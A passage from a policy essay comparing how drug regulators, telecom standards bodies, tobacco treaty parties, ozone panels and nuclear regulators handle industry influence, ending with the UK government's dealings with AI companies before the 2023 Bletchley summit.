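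In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by fixed deadlines, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for those that might offer a major advance. Congress renews the programme every five years after the FDA and industry negotiate its terms, and the current version expires in September 2027. The arrangement gives companies influence over how the agency works, though they cannot buy a particular decision.

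The money increased the agency's expertise. The congressional audit office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the number of reviewers rose by about three-quarters in eight years and the median approval time for standard drugs roughly halved. It also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the act to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after it.

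An average can hide the effect of a deadline on particular decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) used records of new drugs submitted since 1950 and found that, after the act, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. It also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

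Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but this does not fully explain the result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. FDA staff disputed the study's data. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, and suggested that the deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation.

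If these findings are right, the fees gave the regulator more expertise, but the deadlines attached to them sometimes kept reviewers from using it fully. This harm could occur even if no official favoured a company. A regulator could charge compulsory fees without promising companies a deadline for each decision, although American companies accepted the fees largely because they came with faster reviews.

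The EMA depends even more on fees, which supply about nine-tenths of its income. European law also gives the agency's main scientific committee at most 210 days for a standard assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. This lets reviewers pursue a doubt without missing the deadline and gives the company a reason to answer promptly.

### Votes on advisory committees

The FDA often asks panels of outside doctors and scientists whether a drug is safe and effective. It need not follow their advice, but their votes influence the agency and the public. Many specialists in a disease have worked for companies that make drugs for it, so banning all financial ties could exclude people with relevant knowledge. The agency has instead allowed some members with such ties to take part under waivers.

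*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members recused themselves. Excluding members with conflicts from the votes on specific drugs usually made the margins less favourable to the drug, but did not change the majority at any meeting.

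Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, had enough data to distinguish between kinds of tie. The study covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011:

- Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties.
- Members with interests in both that company and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members with no ties.
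- Members who had served on an advisory board only for the company seeking approval had 4.97 times the odds of voting for it.

These odds would raise a member's chance of voting in favour from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent for an exclusive interest and 83 per cent for exclusive service on an advisory board. The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may choose advisers who already like their products. Either way, a regulator that wants impartial advice has reason to exclude advisers with these ties.

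In 2007, before Pham-Kanter's evidence was available, Congress required the FDA to cut the rate at which it granted conflict-of-interest waivers by 5 per cent of the 2007 level each year, for a total cut of 25 per cent by 2012. Patient groups, especially those concerned with rare diseases, complained that strict conflict rules kept knowledgeable specialists off the panels, and Congress removed the cap in 2012. The cap had treated all kinds of tie alike. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a rule against exclusive ties, and especially against recent service on the applicant's advisory board, would remove more bias for each expert excluded. Specialists who work with several competing companies could still take part.

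In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would stop appointing company employees to its committees where the law allowed. Those employees had served as nonvoting industry representatives. Removing them may improve public confidence, but it could not correct the voting pattern that Pham-Kanter found among outside experts.

### Conflict rules at the European Medicines Agency

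The European Medicines Agency relies on thousands of experts from national regulators, universities and hospitals. Each expert declares any interests in drug companies, and the agency publishes the declarations. Experts who work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot take part in assessing medicines. For most past interests, such as consulting, the restrictions ease or end after three years. A former company employee who led the development of a drug can never take part in the agency's decisions about it.

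The agency tightened these rules after several embarrassments. Its executive director, Thomas Lönngren, left at the end of 2010 and planned to advise drug companies. The board initially raised no objection, then imposed restrictions after public criticism. In 2011 the European Parliament postponed approving the agency's accounts, partly over concerns about conflicts of interest. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2012 that none of the four EU agencies it examined, including the EMA, managed conflicts adequately, although it considered the EMA's system among the more advanced. EU staff rules now require departing officials to report new jobs for two years, and in principle bar senior ones from lobbying their former agency for 12 months.

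Companies have also used the rules against the agency, arguing that experts with ties to their competitors had influenced decisions against them. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal of a cancer drug made by the Spanish company PharmaMar, citing experts' links to a university hospital. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment in 2023, after Germany and Estonia argued that too broad a reading of the rules would exclude academic experts. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for another company, D&A Pharma, whose drug for alcohol dependence the European Commission had refused on the agency's advice. It found that the agency should have consulted its standing expert group on psychiatry instead of assembling a new one, and that involving an expert with ties to a rival product had compromised impartiality.

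The agency revised its policy after the 2024 ruling. The change caused an immediate delay. That month the agency postponed an expert meeting on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, for what Eisai, one of the drug's makers, called procedural reasons at the agency. Such fields have few specialists, and many of them have worked on competing drugs. The EMA can still hear from an excluded specialist as an "expert witness", who answers the committee's questions but does not join its deliberations or vote. This keeps much of the specialist's knowledge available without giving them a part in the decision, though it works best when the committee knows enough to ask the right questions.

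### Compulsory trial data

These safeguards would do little if companies could choose which results to show the regulator. US law requires a company seeking approval to submit full reports of its studies, and since 1962 the company has had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA also receives data on individual patients, which its statisticians can reanalyse, and it inspects trial sites. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's files with medical journals. The FDA had judged 51 per cent of 74 antidepressant trials positive, but 94 per cent of those published in journals appeared positive, because many unfavourable trials had gone unpublished or been given a favourable interpretation. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a product until it has seen the evidence, whereas AI safety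 institutes have relied mostly on developers agreeing voluntarily to give them access to models.

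## Telecom companies and standards bodies since 1988

Telecommunications companies usually both draft and adopt their industry's technical rules, whereas drug regulators let companies help draft international guidelines but keep the final vote. Standards bodies write technical specifications that laws or markets then rely on, and in telecommunications most of the people who write them work for firms that will sell the equipment. Europe's national postal and telephone administrations agreed technical rules among themselves until 1988, when they set up the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and opened it to manufacturers and other companies.

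There are practical reasons for this. A phone made by one firm has to work on a network built by another, so rivals must agree on the details before any of them can sell their products. Most engineers who understand the details work for those rivals. Most industrial standards are also voluntary, so a specification achieves little unless companies choose to build to it. Yates and Murphy trace private committees of this kind back to the engineering societies of the late 19th century. The workload is also large. According to an article published by PYMNTS, companies and other members had submitted almost a million written contributions to the main mobile standards body since work on 5G began. Six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54 per cent of the contributions made between 2016 and October 2023.

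### Four ways of deciding

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, with companies as "sector members" | Consensus, with one vote per state as a last resort |
| ETSI | Companies, public administrations and other organisations | Consensus, or a vote in which larger companies count for more |
| 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards | Members of seven regional standards bodies, almost all of them companies | Consensus, or 71 per cent of the votes cast |
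| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Any individual | "Rough consensus", which the chair of each group judges without a formal vote |

ETSI ties votes to a member's size and financial contribution. In a hypothetical body with weighted votes, four large manufacturers from two countries hold 40 votes each, and 20 small members from eight other countries hold two each. A proposal needs 71 per cent of the 200 votes to pass. If the four manufacturers support a proposal and everyone else opposes it, it gets 160 votes, or 80 per cent, and passes. If each country had one vote and each government backed its own companies, the same proposal would get two votes out of ten.

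Under weighted voting, no manufacturer can win alone, but any two of the four can block a proposal that everyone else supports, because the others have only 120 votes, or 60 per cent. A consumer group among the small members would have 1 per cent of the votes. Under voting by country, by contrast, a company could win by persuading eight governments whose countries' members hold only a fifth of the weighted vote. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* considers bodies that give each country an equal vote especially vulnerable to lobbying and vote-packing by stronger participants.

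The ITU tries to distribute influence among its members through its appointments. Its assembly chooses study group chairs, who may serve at most two terms, and prefers candidates from members with the fewest chairs when qualifications are equal. Western companies nevertheless take most of their standards work to industry-run bodies. Chinese companies have found more opportunity at the ITU, whose standards some African and Asian countries adopt as regulation. A company that expects to lose in one body can try another. Huawei took "New IP", its proposal for redesigning the internet's basic protocol, to the ITU, although internet protocols had traditionally been the IETF's business.

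At 3GPP, which ETSI and its partners founded in 1998, each group first tries to reach consensus. If a small minority keeps objecting, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and work continues on the majority's approach unless a member challenges it and it then gets less than 71 per cent in a vote. A corporate group can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries, so in February 2024, 3GPP limited the votes such a group can cast. Under the working procedures that took effect a year later (3GPP, 2025), a working group's chair and two vice-chairs should come from different regions and different corporate groups, unless no other candidate is available. In 2025, for example, one radio working group had a chair from Nokia and vice-chairs from Huawei and Samsung, according to 3GPP's listing.

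The IETF has no formal membership. Engineers argue over proposals on public mailing lists, and the organisation expects them to act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Senior volunteers called area directors appoint the working group chairs. A committee drawn at random from a pool of volunteers picks the area directors. Chairs have wide discretion because they decide when a group has reached rough consensus, which does not require everyone to agree.

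### Patents and delay

A company can earn money for many years from a standard that requires a method the company has patented. Suppose a patented radio method saves a phone maker ten cents per phone compared with a free alternative. Before the standards body chooses, the owner cannot charge more than ten cents per phone. Once the standard requires the method, no one can make a compatible phone without it, so the owner can ask for much more. ETSI therefore asks owners of such "standard-essential" patents to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits the price but does not set it.

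ETSI's patent policy aims for the best technical solution, which may not be the cheapest to license. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* explains that ETSI discourages members from considering licensing costs while developing standards, or discussing them in technical meetings. Competitors who discuss prices risk breaking competition law, so there is a good reason for this. But it means the engineers choosing a technology are not supposed to weigh a cost that phone buyers may eventually bear.

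Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, compared the timing of essential patents with the meetings of a large mobile standards project and checked which inventors attended. They found that many companies applied for patents just before a meeting and then sent the inventors to negotiate the technology into the standard. The timing alone proves little, because inventors can lose the right to a patent if they disclose a method before applying. But these patents also tended to have less technical merit than other essential patents, which suggests that some methods entered the standard because their inventors were there to bargain for them.

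Bargaining over such advantages also takes time. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied why the IETF took longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe measured commercial interest by comparing the number of messages from company and university addresses on a group's mailing list. The study used IETF documents that do not set a standard as a control, because companies have less to fight over in them. It linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard. In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because longer discussion can produce a better choice, but delay becomes wasteful as participants' private stakes in their own technologies grow.

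In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe disputes over standards as wars of attrition, in which the side that can wait longer wins. They find that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can do better than waiting or choosing at random, even without knowing which proposal is superior. Working-group chairs could do this if they were neutral, but most work for companies with a stake in the result.

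### The employers of working-group chairs

Chairs can delay a discussion, accept or reject contributions, and decide whether to call a vote. Volunteers on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, including an employee of a boiler-parts maker, helped to produce a safety ruling that the company used against a rival, Hydrolevel. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law. In a later case TruePosition, which sold technology for locating mobile phones, accused chairs at 3GPP of favouring their employers' proposals. The governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI found no breach of their procedures.

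Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at 3GPP and IETF meetings from the 1990s to 2019. Between 2014 and 2017, employees of the 20 most active companies made up 52 per cent of attendees at 3GPP but held 82 per cent of the chair positions. At the IETF the figures were 20 and 37 per cent.

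Much of this gap reflects experience. The average 3GPP chair had previously attended 113 meetings and had more patents than the average attendee, who had attended 57. After allowing for such differences and for the companies' overall involvement in standards, Baron and Kanevskaia found no remaining advantage at 3GPP for employees of the five most active companies. At the IETF, however, an employee of one of those five companies still had about twice the odds of becoming a chair as a comparable person from the next 15 companies.

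Baron and Kanevskaia then followed people who changed employers, since a person's ability stays much the same when the employer changes. Some changed employers only because one company bought another, so in those cases the company could not have hired them because they were already about to become chairs. Once again, joining one of the top five companies raised a person's chances of becoming a chair at the IETF but not at 3GPP, although the estimate based on mergers was only weakly significant. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that explicit rules for balancing representation among companies work better than asking people to act independently of their employers.

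This result is surprising, but the study compares only two bodies, which differ in many other ways, and it covers who became a chair, not how chairs behaved. Qualcomm and Intel, two of the 20 companies, also sponsored the research centre where Baron worked.

The same records help test American officials' warnings that Chinese chairs could tilt mobile standards against US companies. *Global Rivalry* found that Chinese participants held a smaller share of chairs than of seats at 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes Wi-Fi standards. Huawei had more chairs than its attendance would suggest, but so did other large companies. American trade restrictions also disrupted the bodies. For a short time in 2019, 3GPP chairs had to open meetings with a statement about compliance with US export rules, and the IEEE, a major engineering association, issued a statement on the restrictions, then reversed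 it after members objected.

### The European reform of 2022

The European Commission often asks ETSI, or CEN and CENELEC, which cover most other products, to write standards that support EU laws. If a company follows one of these "harmonised" standards, its product is legally presumed to meet the law's essential requirements. The votes of private companies could therefore help decide what counts as compliance with a public law.

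In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than bodies representing the whole range of stakeholders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) addressed this by reserving three decisions on EU-requested standards for representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request;
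- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

The rules have applied since 9 July 2023, and the Commission may send requests only to bodies that follow them. National bodies from outside the European Economic Area can still take part, but they cannot block a standard that the area's own national bodies support. CEN-CENELEC (2023) reported that its technical boards had agreed unanimously on how to comply. The change mattered more at ETSI, where companies are themselves members, than at CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies.

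The regulation's preamble says that decisions on such standards must take account of EU interests and values as well as the public interest. The governments that agreed the reform also had commercial aims. Jozef Síkela, the Czech trade minister, said it would help Europe's competitiveness, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and European Parliament agree on adapting EU standardisation rules*. The preamble does not name any standard that companies had distorted, so the reform corrected an imbalance of power but is not evidence that capture had taken place.

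The reform covers only standards that the Commission has requested, and companies still draft them. National standards bodies rely heavily on companies in their own countries, so a national vote may reflect an agreement among local firms. Like the drug regulators' exclusive vote on ICH guidelines, the reform works best if the voters know enough to spot a draft's flaws. The same rules govern the European committees writing standards for AI.

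### Rival companies and absent users

Public attendance lists, contributions and lists of chairs made it possible to measure which companies dominated 3GPP and to find patents filed just before meetings. These records do not stop companies from dominating a standards body or timing patents this way, but they give rivals and researchers evidence to support complaints.

Open membership has limited company influence less than one might expect. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, yet 73 per cent of the IETF's chairs between 2014 and 2017 worked for companies, compared with 52 per cent of attendees. Following a working group for years takes time that employers pay for and most volunteers cannot spare. Outsiders have even more difficulty influencing 3GPP, because voting rights depend on attendance, and at a face-to-face meeting only people in the room may vote or formally object.

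The strongest limits on single companies are the 71 per cent threshold, the cap on votes by corporate groups, and the rules that spread chairs among regions and companies. They work because rivals have reasons to enforce them. A network operator that will pay for patent licences, for example, has reason to resist a manufacturer that hopes to sell them. The protection disappears when the companies' interests coincide, for instance if a privacy feature would raise costs for all of them.

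Letting public-interest groups participate does not solve this problem. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, approved a specification that lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and consortium member, opposed it and resigned after losing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires European standards bodies to encourage participation by small businesses and by consumer, environmental and social groups, but it does not give them a deciding vote.

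In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) use case studies of international accounting and product standards, and surveys of companies in the United States and Europe, to explain why some interests do better than others in private rule-making. The companies that gained most came from countries whose domestic institutions fitted the international body well, so they heard of proposals early and could present a common position. European firms, organised through a single national body in each country, often had this advantage over American firms, whose system contained many competing standards organisations. The losers had to pay to switch to someone else's standard. This matches Lall's finding that banks gained from learning of the Basel agenda early. Consumers are at a greater disadvantage than any of these companies because they rarely have an organisation that follows technical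 drafts.

More funding would help consumer groups attend standards committees, but some questions may not belong there. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that the EU stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also proposes that the Commission's own scrutiny board check that new product laws do not hand law-making to standards bodies.

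## Industry's part in tobacco, ozone and nuclear safety rules

BEUC's proposal would keep companies away from a few questions about rights and values. Most of the world's governments have gone further with tobacco, promising to keep the whole industry out of tobacco policy. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty that took effect in 2005, has more than 180 parties. Its Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law.

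### Excluding tobacco companies

Article 5.3 is a single sentence, and in 2008 the parties explained how to apply it in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, its help with drafting legislation, and voluntary codes offered in place of enforceable law. They should not appoint tobacco industry employees to bodies that set health policy or to delegations attending the treaty's meetings. The guidelines also apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

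Governments still need some information from the companies, and the guidelines advise them to require reports on production, market share, marketing costs, lobbying and political contributions, with mandatory penalties for false statements.

The treaty's members had unusually good evidence for this hard line. WHO experts had studied the tobacco industry's internal documents, and the World Health Assembly cited their finding that the industry had operated for years "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments". Carpenter and Moss argue that a diagnosis of capture requires this kind of proof of intent, and few industries have left such a record.

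Governments also lose little expertise by excluding tobacco companies. Independent medical research established that smoking kills, and a finance ministry can raise a tobacco tax without a manufacturer's help. Officials also could not expect any tobacco company to support strong rules against its rivals, because a fall in smoking hurts them all.

The guidelines are recommendations, and many governments follow them poorly. The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) covers 100 countries. Scores worsened in 46 and improved in 34, where governments had, for example, become more open or adopted procedures for contact with the industry. Companies often went around health ministries. *2025 global tobacco industry interference index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) describes them persuading finance, trade and agriculture ministries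 to press the industry's case with health officials, although the guidelines apply to every branch of government.

Governments that disclose their contacts with industry may still reveal little. British departments publish only limited details of their meetings with tobacco representatives, not full minutes, according to the University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*.

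Civil society groups score each country on 20 questions using public information, according to the Global Tobacco Index (2025) website. Many of these groups campaign for tobacco control, and they may find less information about secretive governments. The index also mixes influence with policy. New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of its "smokefree generation" law, which would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008, among the main reasons. The new government also wanted the tax revenue, so the repeal alone does not show that companies caused it. The index is therefore better evidence of access than of capture, and it does not measure whether Article 5.3 has reduced smoking.

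### Industry engineers on the ozone panels

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments needed to know how quickly makers of refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers could do without these chemicals. Many of the engineers who knew worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel therefore includes such engineers on its technical committees, each covering a group of uses. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers.

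Governments ask the questions and make the decisions. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bar the panel from recommending policy or judging national plans. It can make technical recommendations only when governments request them. For example, if a country wants to keep using a banned substance, a committee assesses whether workable alternatives exist, and a meeting of all the parties decides whether to grant an exemption.

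The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. A technical assessment in 1989 concluded that they could eliminate almost all production by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to a full phase-out by that date, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They also ended new production of halons, gases used to fight fires, from 1994. The halon committee, which included fire-protection engineers and large users, advised that recycled stocks could meet the remaining essential needs, and governments granted no exemptions for 1994.

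The panel deserves only part of the credit. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, as evidence of ozone damage mounted. Once the treaty had committed countries to phasing out the old chemicals, companies could profit from showing that a replacement worked, and an engineer who exaggerated the difficulties risked contradiction from a competitor.

The same incentive could bias engineers towards the replacement chemicals that their employers sold. Chemical companies promoted HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs, and HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Environmental campaigners accused the refrigeration experts of favouring these products over cheap hydrocarbons such as isobutane. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so the experts also had a safety reason for caution, and their preference does not prove bias. But in 2016 governments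 had to amend the treaty to cut HFCs as well.

Methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil, caused further disputes. Industrial countries agreed to stop ordinary use by 2005 but allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, so a committee's advice on exemption requests could affect the livelihoods of particular groups of growers. After disagreements over the first requests, governments rewrote the committee's working procedures in 2004.

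General rules on conflicts of interest developed slowly. Governments adopted a code of conduct for the panel in 1996 and replaced its disclosure provisions in 2006 through UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*. The panel drafted its own recusal guidelines, but in 2011 governments asked it to revise them in light of other international bodies' rules. Governments adopted the final version in 2012 in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*.

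Members now declare their interests every year, and UNEP publishes the declarations. Marta Pizano, a Colombian consultant who co-chairs both the panel and its methyl bromide committee, disclosed that she often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects and has dealt with methyl bromide users in many countries. A ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject. Disclosure lets governments take the ties into account, and a member can step out of any work affected by a conflict.

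These rules cannot explain the panel's early success, because most of the decisions on CFCs and halons came before them. The early work depended more on governments setting the goal and keeping the final decision. The rules matter more for later questions where members' private interests differ, such as which substitute to prefer or which growers deserve an exemption.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

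Nuclear regulators in the United States collect much of their information directly. Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own engineers full-time at power plants, much as bank supervisors place examiners inside banks. A trial in the mid-1970s found that on-site inspectors used their time better than visiting ones. The NRC considered putting inspectors in control rooms around the clock but decided against it.

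Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a plant must give these inspectors immediate access equal to that of its own employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. It must also provide a private, rent-free office and may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. The NRC can respond to an inspector's findings with violation notices and fines, and can order a reactor to shut down.

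Inspectors usually live near the plants they oversee. NRC (2022) guidance discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. They may not own shares in certain nuclear companies. They must also move on after a fixed time, but the NRC has repeatedly extended that limit:

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the limit or change |
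|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To preserve objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High moving costs and staff turnover |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget savings |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's top staff official, gives the reasons for the first two limits. An NRC memorandum (1998) and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) record the later changes. The NRC did not base any of these extensions on a finding that inspectors stayed impartial for longer.

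The General Accounting Office's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* estimated in 1983 that a forced move would cost an inspector $7,700 on average. The NRC had not yet enforced its limit on inspectors' time at one site because it feared resignations.

Many inspectors left long before the five-year limit. Callan found that in November 1997 junior resident inspectors had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant and senior ones 2.1 years. More than a fifth of all resident inspectors left the programme that fiscal year. Callan thought the limit appeared to have helped objectivity, but did not measure this. The NRC's present metric for objectivity tracks the variety of inspectors' experience, which is only a proxy for sound judgement. The metric received the worst rating, red, for 2025. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight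 Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) attributed this to that year's government shutdown.

The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at a plant, but the best-documented cases of industry influence at the agency arose among staff and managers away from the plants, whom the limit does not cover. In 2001 the agency let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection of its reactor for about six weeks. When the plant shut down in early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the operator. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reported that the chairman sharply criticised that finding.

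In August 2019, industry representatives held a private "drop-in" meeting with managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can start fires. The representatives said the test procedures were inadequate, and a manager agreed and stopped the tests the same day. NRC policy allows such meetings only for general exchanges of information, but the participants had discussed technical details of a matter under review. The NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The inspector general found that undocumented contacts had influenced the decision to stop the tests. This is close to capture on a small scale, because the agency changed course at the industry's request and the public gained nothing.

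The NRC has recently relied more on plant operators. In March 2026 it approved changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent but keep two resident inspectors at each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 operators will also lead the mock attacks that test their own security, with the NRC observing. Inspections supplied much of the evidence of good performance, so with fewer inspection hours the NRC could be slower to notice a decline. It plans an overall assessment by December 2028.

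### Peer review among nuclear operators

American plant operators also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had urged the industry to police its own standards of excellence. INPO's teams evaluate each plant against standards stricter than the law requires. INPO has no legal authority, so it relies on pressure from other operators to get plants to improve.

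*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the industry after Three Mile Island, explains why that pressure worked. Another serious accident at any plant could have ruined every operator, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. INPO graded the plants and announced the best and worst at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. If plant managers resisted, INPO could appeal to their chief executive or board, as it did over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers the company eventually replaced. The NRC had ordered that plant shut in 1987 after learning that control-room operators slept on duty, so the regulator's legal power reinforced INPO's pressure. The industry's safety record improved in these years, but both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plants, so the record cannot show that peer review alone would succeed.

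INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this leaves the public with less information about plant safety. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was then substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But in 1982 the agency had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO did similar work. About 12 times over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already alerted operators privately. A review that the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but operators rejected the idea.

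INPO also worked with the NRC to prepare the agency's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which other governments use to review American nuclear safety. INPO wrote the section on the industry's own efforts.

### What each design requires

Governments can exclude an industry when they can make good policy without its knowledge. This is not the case for AI, because only the developers can provide access to their unreleased models. But governments could adopt some of the tobacco rules without losing the industry's expertise. An AI ministry could publish its contacts with companies and refuse a voluntary code offered in place of a law while still consulting company engineers.

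Including company engineers under disclosure rules, as the ozone panels do, works best when governments have already agreed on a goal. The panels' experts mostly advised on how fast to phase out a chemical and what could replace it. AI experts often face more open questions, such as which risks deserve attention at all, and company employees could have far more influence over the answers.

Inspectors stationed on site rely less on an industry's goodwill, but their access depends on a licence that the regulator can suspend. American law requires no such licence for building AI models, although some members of Congress have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Rotating the evaluators would also require enough trained successors. Without those successors, an agency would probably let evaluators stay longer, as the NRC did with its inspectors.

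## Companies and advisers before the Bletchley summit, May to October 2023

In 2023 British officials had no legal power to license AI developers or inspect their models, so the government asked companies for access. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three companies at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, describes them sitting down at the cabinet table, six months after ChatGPT's release. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. The three agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million.

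On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the same three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The commitment was voluntary. He also promised the first global summit on AI safety. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody outside knew what the companies had agreed to share. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that few details were available even in November.

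The government needed outside help because it had little machine-learning expertise of its own. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak appointed in June to chair the taskforce, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023) that when he arrived, the technology department had one person with a machine-learning background, a special adviser who had left a PhD to work there. After 11 weeks the taskforce had ten people with experience of the most advanced models, and was competing with private employers that offered ten times the pay. Hogarth wanted the state to test models itself so that it would not have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". The taskforce depended on companies for models and some of its recruits, but its purpose was to reduce the government's reliance on them.

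The government's emphasis was also changing. Its white paper on AI in March had stressed innovation and a light touch, but by the autumn the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was asking the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, about an apparent shift in strategy. The companies' warnings may have contributed to the shift, but others were giving similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, met ministers two weeks before the Downing Street meeting. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that, just before Sunak announced the summit, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

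Sunak had political reasons too. In his June speech, he said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and the best country in which to build a technology business. By October he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

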